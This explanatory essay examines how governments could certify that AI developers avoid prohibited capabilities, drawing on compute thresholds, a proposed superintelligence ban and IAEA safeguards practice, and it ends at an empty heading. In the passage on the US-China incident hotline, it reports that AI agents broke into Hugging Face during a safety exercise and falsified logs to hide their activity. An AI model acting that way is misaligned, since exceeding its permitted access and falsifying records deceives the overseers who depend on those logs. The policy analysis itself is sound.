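# Government certification that AI developers are not building prohibited capabilities, and the effect of waivers

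## What a government certification is and where AI stands

A government certification is a signed official finding that a stated condition is met, and a legal consequence depends on that finding. Governments mostly use certifications when they are worried about conduct they cannot observe directly. In 1985, for example, the US Congress barred aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified in writing each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. For artificial intelligence, the equivalent would be an official certifying, every year or every few months, that a given company or country is not building a prohibited capability, meaning an AI ability that a law or agreement forbids anyone to develop.

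Certification begins when a developer or a state makes a statement about its own conduct. A government gathers evidence on whether the statement is true, and an official signs a finding. The finding goes to a legislature or a treaty body and determines whether aid continues or sanctions are imposed. Many laws also allow a waiver, which lets an official cancel the consequence.

The later steps affect the earlier ones. An official who knows that an honest finding will end aid to an ally has a reason to soften it. A waiver weakens that reason, because the official can report the violation and the aid can continue. A waiver also gives the violator reason to expect little penalty if caught.

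Much also depends on what happens if nobody signs a certification. Under the Pakistan law, aid stopped without one. Under the US Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991, sanctions begin only after the president determines that a government has used such weapons, so nothing changes if the president makes no determination. Legislators could write an AI law either way, and their choice would decide who gains from delay.

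### The terms

Officials and journalists use several of the words in this field loosely. The differences matter mainly because they settle who has signed what.

A certification comes from a government, as the president's finding on Pakistan did. An attestation is a signed statement by a developer or other private party about its own conduct, such as a chief executive's letter stating that the company trained no model above a certain size this quarter. A company that makes a false attestation misleads the government, while a government that makes a false certification misleads its legislature or treaty partners, possibly without knowing it.

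A declaration is a party's own account of its sites, equipment or activities, which others may check. For instance, states that join the Chemical Weapons Convention list their stockpiles and the plants that produced them. Verification means gathering and checking evidence about whether a party is following a rule. Under the same convention, international inspectors visit the plants and count the munitions. Inspectors can start from a declaration, but it does not help them find undeclared activity, meaning work at a site, or of a kind, that the party has not reported.

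A waiver is a legal power to set aside a penalty or requirement in a particular case, even though the conditions for applying it are met. In September 2001 President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan, although both countries still had their weapons. An exemption is a class of cases that the law leaves out. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A waiver leaves a record because somebody has to decide on it and sign it. An exempt company needs no licence, so there may be no decision for anyone to examine later.

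### Frontier developers and training compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Developers do not write a model's abilities in by hand, so they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards, and they sometimes find abilities they did not aim for. This makes it harder for an AI developer to certify that it is not building a prohibited capability than for the operator of a centrifuge plant, whose engineers know what the machines are for.

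Partly for this reason, lawmakers often write rules about something easier to count, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the chips actually reach, and the length of the training run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer.

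A developer can calculate a run's training compute before it begins, and a large run uses so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. A finding that nobody passed 10²⁵ operations is therefore much easier to support than a finding that nobody built a particular capability. But compute is only an input, and better training methods can produce the same capability with less of it, so the compute finding gives weaker assurance that nobody built the capability.

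### States, companies and buyers

A government can make a finding about a foreign state, a domestic company, or a foreign buyer of controlled goods. The signing official can know much more about some of these than others.

A foreign state is usually the hardest to monitor. The certifying government has no right of entry unless a treaty grants one, and it relies on international inspectors, its own intelligence services, or both. Its leverage is aid, trade and sanctions. The American findings on Pakistan's and Iran's nuclear programmes were of this type, and a finding about Chinese AI laboratories would be too.

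A government can demand records from a domestic company, send inspectors and prosecute lies, provided the legislature has given it those powers. The difficulty is more the government's motive, since it may badly want the company to succeed. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States must win the AI race with China and that he would not "stifle growth", MeriTalk reported. An official in his administration who had to certify that American laboratories were obeying a ban would know which answer the president preferred. A Chinese official would presumably feel the same pressure.

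When a foreign company wants to buy controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, the exporting government has great power over the sale but little once the goods ship. Its finding about the end user, the person or body that finally uses the item, can be wrong when it is made or become wrong later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes both problems. It cites a *New York Times* investigation that found the US Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers from them, including firms with ties to suppliers of China's military. It also describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that was accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

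### Where AI stands in December 2026

No government publicly certifies, at fixed intervals, that AI developers are not building prohibited capabilities. Nobody outside government can rule out a classified finding, but a secret certificate could not reassure the public, which is a large part of its purpose.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that there are still almost no bans on building AI capabilities for a government to certify compliance with. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligent AI, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was still urging Congress to pass such a ban, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The EU's AI Act bans some practices,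 such as social scoring, but those bans apply to selling and using AI systems and do not restrict what a laboratory may build.

Parts of a certification process already exist. Companies make voluntary commitments to governments, as in the White House Accord of September 2026. Congress may require more of them. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising her FRONTIER Act to impose disclosure requirements and audits on developers over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its own successors with few people involved. The Commerce Department already decides which Chinese companies may buy H200 chips, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would permanently bar them from buying the most advanced chips. None of these measures involves an official regularly certifying that prohibited work is not taking place.

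### The United Nations and the US-China dialogue

The United States has ruled out the most ambitious kind of arrangement for governments to certify AI development to one another. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". MeriTalk reported that he supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance, and that he urged other countries to legislate for their own people. Taken at face value, this position excludes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites around the world. It still allows an American official to make certifications to Congress, and it allows deals between two governments.

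Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that "superintelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence", which he said made the technology "sound fake". His administration now applies the word to AI of every kind, but people who want to ban superintelligence generally mean machines far more capable than humans. In the administration's usage, an official who certified that nobody was building superintelligence would be saying that nobody was building AI.

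He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led a first conversation on AI as part of trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry confirmed the conversation at a briefing, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

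An incident channel lets one government warn or reassure the other when something has gone wrong, while a certification requires an official to sign a finding that all is well. Both would need many of the same arrangements. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and probably technical staff assigned to the job. It is hard to see how an official could certify much about a company without the same reporting duty.

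Triolo thought a likely trigger for the hotline would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The choice of threshold matters because Triolo's would almost certainly be met far more often. VOA also cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That should worry a certifying official at least as much as hotline staff, since a developer's logs are among the first things an inspector would ask for.

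Bessent set out his aims for the next round on 10 November. They included sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods is probably the more useful aim for certification, because neither government could place much trust in the other's finding without knowing how the other tests its models. These aims don't imply that a treaty is coming, though. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

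It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. No account of a meeting on that day had appeared by early December, so the officials may have met quietly, postponed the session or dropped it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what these would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported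 that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, so an official who had to certify compliance today would have to decide both without agreed definitions.

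## What counts as a prohibited AI capability and how the claim is worded

An official certifying that nobody is building a prohibited capability would need clearer terms than those Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen. The law has to define the capability, and the official has to state in the certificate what is being claimed about the company or country, for instance that it does not have the capability or is not building it. The wording of either the definition or the claim can determine whether any evidence could show the certificate to be false.

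### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a law forbids AI systems that can break into a power grid's control computers without human help. Under that law, an official could sign at least five different statements about a company.

The claim "The company does not possess such a system" is false if the company has even one. To disprove it, an inspector would have to find the model on the company's computers and show in a test that it can do the forbidden thing. The US law on Pakistan used this wording, which can stay true while a party does everything short of finishing the device. With AI, the company may not know that the claim is false, because nobody has tried the right test.

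*The company is not developing such a system.* This claim is false if work is in progress, even if the work never succeeds. The evidence would be training runs, project plans, data collected for the purpose and staff assigned to it. The main advantage of this wording is that it covers the period when a government could still prevent the system from being completed. But training a general programming model uses chips in much the same way as training a hacking model. If "developing" means working toward the prohibited ability on purpose, the official needs evidence of that purpose. If it includes any work that happens to produce the ability, nobody can tell whether the claim is true until the training run is over and testers have examined the result.

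If the official certifies that the company does not intend to develop such a system, internal plans, budgets, instructions and testimony could contradict the claim. A later violation would not disprove it, since the company may have changed its mind after the official signed. A discreet company could make the claim nearly impossible to refute. For superintelligence, though, it might be the easiest claim to refute, because many AI laboratories openly state their aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, notes that many laboratories aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks.

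The claim may be that *the company has stayed below a measurable limit*, such as 10²⁵ operations in any training run. Records of a higher figure would disprove it. This is the easiest of these claims to check, but it covers the amount of computation rather than any capability involving power grids.

The government can certify that it has no information that the company has a prohibited system. This claim is about the government's own files, so it can be true even if the company has such systems, as long as nothing in the files shows this when the official signs. An agency that never looked could sign honestly, and searching harder would make it more likely to find a reason not to sign. A US bill on chip exports uses wording of this kind. I think such a claim would still give the legislature some information if the government has good intelligence and a legal duty to search, but how much depends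 on the search, which the wording does not describe.

### Defining a capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most direct attempt in Congress to define a forbidden AI capability. Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Tex.) announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, both of which went to committee. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

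*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary for the September announcement, gave two definitions, and a system would need to meet only one. One covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in a wide range of cognitive work, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The other covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

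The sponsors had changed their description by 23 September. Their statement that day, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Matching human performance was no longer enough to qualify, and the sponsors had dropped the word "undermining".

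This change could affect a real model. On the day of the first announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that performs about as well as people across cognitive work. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the "match or exceed" definition the sponsors published that day, but it might well not meet the later one. An official with the same evidence could therefore have had to refuse a certificate under the first definition but been free to sign it under the second.

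Neither description specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading specialist, or how to count domains. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed people in nine domains out of ten would meet the sponsors' definition but not this one.

Without the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", a company could stop one easy step short of the forbidden ability and truthfully deny having it. That step could be fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. But the phrase also requires the official to certify the results of modifications that nobody has made. "Easily" might mean an afternoon's work or three months' work by specialists. A drafter could define it with a number, such as fine-tuning that uses less than one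 percent of the original training compute. The sponsors' 23 September statement omits the phrase, although that press statement may only be shortening the bill's wording.

Testing whether a system could disempower humanity is harder still, because only a catastrophe would conclusively show it. Testers have to look for component abilities instead. Some of these fall under the bill's category of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

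Accounts differ on the legal effect of these characteristics. Roll Call reported that Casar described a ban on systems that display them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the official section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because a warning sign would lead to more testing, while a banned characteristic would prevent the official from signing the certification. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If the capacity to deceive were enough to break the ban, no official could honestly certify any leading developer today.

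Casar also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as happening "without human input". Read literally, that phrase would let a company comply by keeping one engineer to approve each step. A useful certificate would have to state how much of the work people must do.

All these definitions depend on testing, and a test that finds no prohibited ability shows only that the testers could not bring it out with the methods they tried. The sponsors' answer is continuous oversight by a new federal agency. According to their summary, the agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Those last two duties make sense only if the agency will sometimes find a forbidden capability after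 a company has created it. The summary does not list a periodic certificate among the agency's duties.

Unlike a claim about possession, the penalties depend on what people knew. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected to a violation. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reported.

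Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A company that unexpectedly produced a prohibited capability might therefore have committed no crime, but a certificate that it lacked the capability would still be false. The penalties could also discourage companies from testing thoroughly, because a prosecutor could use their knowledge of a bad result against them. A company that refused to test despite clear warnings would also face legal risk, so the net effect is hard to predict.

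### Defining a limit

The temporary part of the sponsors' bill would pause "advanced AI systems," which it defines by training compute. Stan reported a threshold of 10²⁵ operations from the section-by-section summary. The Standard's account of the House bill also gives a threshold of at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. The sponsors' definitions of superintelligence do not use this threshold, so a model below it could still break the permanent ban.

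The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Until then, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems or deploy unreleased ones. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reported. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

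An official could use records of large computing clusters to certify compliance with much of the pause. Certifying that nobody had fine-tuned a covered model would require much closer supervision than certifying that nobody had trained a new one, because fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the chips needed for the original training.

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a higher threshold for an advanced system. The threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be advanced under the Sanders bill but not under S. 2938.

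Scher and colleagues propose far lower limits in a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By their figures, two models that anyone can download and run already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

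The draft sets low limits on training compute because nobody knows how much would produce especially dangerous capabilities, and because its authors think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The draft would allow people to keep using current AI, but they acknowledge that it would give up beneficial capabilities that larger models might bring.

The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at 40 percent of that speed perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a training run would reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days and the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ in about five years. Within a month, an unmonitored group could therefore carry out a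 run that needed approval, but it would struggle to complete a prohibited one unless it obtained more chips or combined several clusters.

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed compute limit becomes ineffective. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer needs only an eighth as much after three years. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would then permit capabilities that originally took 8 × 10²⁵, and developers could still truthfully certify that they had stayed below it. To keep blocking the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to cut the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁴.

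Adjusting the threshold annually is one way to account for improvements in training methods, provided the official who sets it can estimate how fast those methods are improving. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change the thresholds in their proposed agreement after it takes effect. They accept that models trained at the upper limit would be more capable by then, potentially much more so. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

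### Defining forbidden research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence, especially improvements to the algorithms and software that developers use to train models. They would also restrict research that would make the agreement harder to verify. This would presumably include a method for splitting one large training run across many clusters of 16 chips, since it would let people avoid the monitored facilities.

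Such a ban is much harder to certify than a compute limit. Researchers can do much of the work with a notebook and a few chips, and the same result can have different uses. An engineer who finds a way to train a small translation model with half the compute may also have found a way to do the same for a frontier model. Whether her research is forbidden may depend on whether she knew or intended that the method would work at a larger scale. An official would therefore have to certify what thousands of people know and intend.

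The authors answer that the restrictions would be narrow, applying only to research that moves toward superintelligence or undermines the agreement, and that the coalition would combine legal prohibitions with several forms of verification. The limits on chips would also help, because a researcher with a forbidden idea would still need the computing power to test it at scale. I think this answer is reasonable for work that needs large experiments but weak for ideas that can be written down and kept until someone obtains the chips. The authors concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective.

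Dropping the research ban would not solve the problem, because better methods would steadily allow developers to build more capable AI within the compute limit. An official could certify compliance with that limit more confidently than anything else in the agreement, but the certificate would provide less assurance about capabilities as methods improved.

### One training run under five wordings

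Alder is an invented company subject to a law against AI systems that can break into a power grid's control computers. The law also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to do this, and it limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations.

Alder trains a general programming model from 1 to 24 March. It uses 10,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Alder's plans mention only a programming assistant, and the model fails the standard hacking tests. An official signs a certificate on 31 March.

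In May an outside researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model for two days on a few chips, after which the copy can break into a simulated grid. She tells Alder, which keeps the original model for programming and does no further training. Neither tells the government. A second certificate is due on 30 June.

| What the official certifies about Alder | 31 March | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| It does not possess such a system | False, though nobody knows | False, and Alder knows |
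| It is not developing such a system | True if developing requires a purpose; false if any work that produces the ability counts | True, since the work has stopped |
| It does not intend to develop such a system | True | True |
| It has stayed below 10²⁵ operations | True | True |
| The government has no information that it has such a system | True | True, because nobody has told the government |

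Some of these answers would change if the law covered only abilities that a model exhibits in its current form. Alder could then truthfully deny possessing a forbidden system on both dates, but the researcher could not, at least while she kept her modified copy.

Under the limit of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, Alder's run would have exceeded the limit by a factor of eight. The official could have known this from the plans before the run began. But the same limit would also have prohibited a harmless model of the same size and allowed a smaller model with the same hacking ability as Alder's.

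Whether the June certificate about the government's information is true depends on whether the researcher phoned the government to report her result. If she had reported it to the energy department, an official at the commerce department might still have signed in good faith, and lawyers could argue over whether "the government" had the information. A drafter could avoid that argument by naming the agencies whose files the official must search.

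A longer certificate could have been more useful in March. The official might certify that Alder had completed no run above 10²⁵ operations, that testers had examined every model above some lower size, and that none had shown the forbidden ability even after two days of fine-tuning. Records could disprove any part that was false. The official would probably have had to refuse to sign if the testers had thought to fine-tune Alder's model on attacks against power grids.

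## How inspectors and governments reach a finding in arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has reported every year for decades on whether states are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. Like the official who had to certify Alder, its staff must decide how much to claim about work they may never have seen. Their reports are probably the closest precedent for a regular official finding that nobody is building something forbidden, though they are not certifications in the strict sense because no penalty follows automatically.

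### From a state's declaration to the agency's conclusion

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to build nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA checks, which the agency calls safeguards. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, then declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes one of the main documents, an itemised list of the type, quantity, location and form of all the material at a facility.

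The agency has to establish whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state reported it, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI.

Checking correctness is largely accounting. For each facility, analysts calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

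Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should end the year with 250 kg. If the closing count finds 242 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. But if the plant can measure its receipts only to within 1 percent, the error could be as large as 10 kg, so inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether any plutonium is missing.

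Inspectors therefore visit the plant to measure material and take samples. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone opened or moved a container while they were away. They usually check a random selection of items. If a store holds 200 containers and the operator has emptied 10, an inspector who opens 30 at random has about an 81 percent chance of finding at least one empty container. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

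At headquarters, analysts compare what the state reported with what the inspectors collected, and with outside information such as satellite images, scientific articles and tips from other governments. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. A state that lies in its declaration could be contradicted by evidence it doesn't control.

About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state from the comparison and reports it to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board decides whether to release the resulting Safeguards Statement to the public. In *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), Australia asked the board to release the latest one.

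### Iraq and the broader conclusion

Before the 1990s, the agency mostly checked whether declarations were correct, and its standard finding was that states had not diverted declared material to weapons. Iraq's case showed that this finding could offer little assurance. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel and reported no diversion.

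After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

A lack of information limited inspectors in Iraq at least as much as a lack of legal authority did. Iraq's safeguards agreement already covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, and the agency could have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site. But it needed a reason to ask about a particular building, and routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities gave it none.

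In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol must also report on, among other things, uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for particles left by past enrichment.

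With this access the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. It must first find no indication that the state diverted declared material or that undeclared material or activities exist. Without a protocol, or while the evaluation of undeclared activity continues, the agency concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. The evaluation can take years. Japan's protocol entered into force in December 1999, and the agency first drew the broader conclusion about Japan for 2003.

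Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority summarised the Safeguards Statement for 2025, which covers 190 states:

| Agreement with the IAEA | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of undeclared activity continues |
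| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 1 (Iran) | Declared material remained in peaceful activities at sites unaffected by the military attacks of June 2025; no conclusion about material at some attacked sites |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 11 | None |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear powers | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
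| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |

The 11 states without a conclusion still use an old version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the old text was a weakness in the system. The agency no longer draws conclusions about states that keep it because, it says, the text severely limits its ability to reach a credible one. Most of these states probably have nothing to hide. An official with no right to inspect an AI company could likewise decline to sign, instead of certifying that the government has no information against the company.

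A state can also lack the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. The agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine in 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some previously declared material, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). Inspectors found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. A law that cut off aid to any state without the broader conclusion would have cut off aid to Ukraine because it had been invaded.

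Strictly speaking, "no indication" is a statement about the agency's own files, like the certificate that a government has no information about Alder. It carries more weight than the certificate because the agreement and protocol specify much of the search behind it. Even the broader conclusion covers only nuclear material, so it could still be true if a team were designing a warhead on paper.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

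The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains that states handle suspected violations through consultation and cooperation. States can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

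*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a standard for judging such cases from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Nitze considered verification effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. The convention failed that test badly, since it had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected.

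It is less clear how much inspections would have helped. The equipment for growing anthrax can also make vaccines, and Iraq hid a nuclear bomb programme from inspectors who visited regularly. Inspectors would have needed access to sites the Soviet Union had not declared, and probably a tip about where to go.

The US government had reached its own finding before Pasechnik left. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme that violated the convention. He was right about the programme, but his report also made an official finding that the Soviets were involved in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. A group of scientists later argued that the "yellow rain" offered as evidence of those attacks was bee droppings.

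### The State Department's annual report

Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires the president to report to Congress every year on whether the United States and other countries are complying with arms-control agreements. The report is due by 15 April, according to PolicyRisk's *§2593a Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the department drafts the report, and its arms-control bureau leads the work on compliance, using evidence from the intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence must concur. The department also consults the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials put some findings only in secret or top secret annexes, so the public version can leave out an accusation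 that members of Congress have read.

The department calls an action a "violation" when it determines that the action breaks a legally binding agreement. For political commitments, which are not legally binding, it uses "non-adherence". If officials have reason to believe that a state may have broken a rule but the facts or the law remain uncertain, they report a "compliance concern" or an "adherence concern". They make no findings solely about possible future violations.

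In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the department found North Korea in violation of its IAEA safeguards obligations. Its finding on Burma was much weaker. The available evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the NPT that year, but the United States remained concerned about its lack of transparency over past nuclear work. An official who had similar evidence about an AI company, but could only certify yes or no, would have to overstate the evidence in one direction or the other.

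The department also assesses its own government, and it found the United States in compliance with all its obligations in 2024. These included New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, although the United States was withholding data and refusing Russian inspections. The department called these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations, which may be correct, but it was judging its own government's conduct.

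Rivals have a reason to dismiss the State Department's compliance report, and they do. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman complained that the 2021 edition lacked conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. American critics had made a similar complaint about the 2020 edition in the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*. But the department does not always find against rivals. In 2021 it certified that Russia was complying with New START, despite some questions about how Russia was carrying out the treaty.

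### Inspectors and governments as authors

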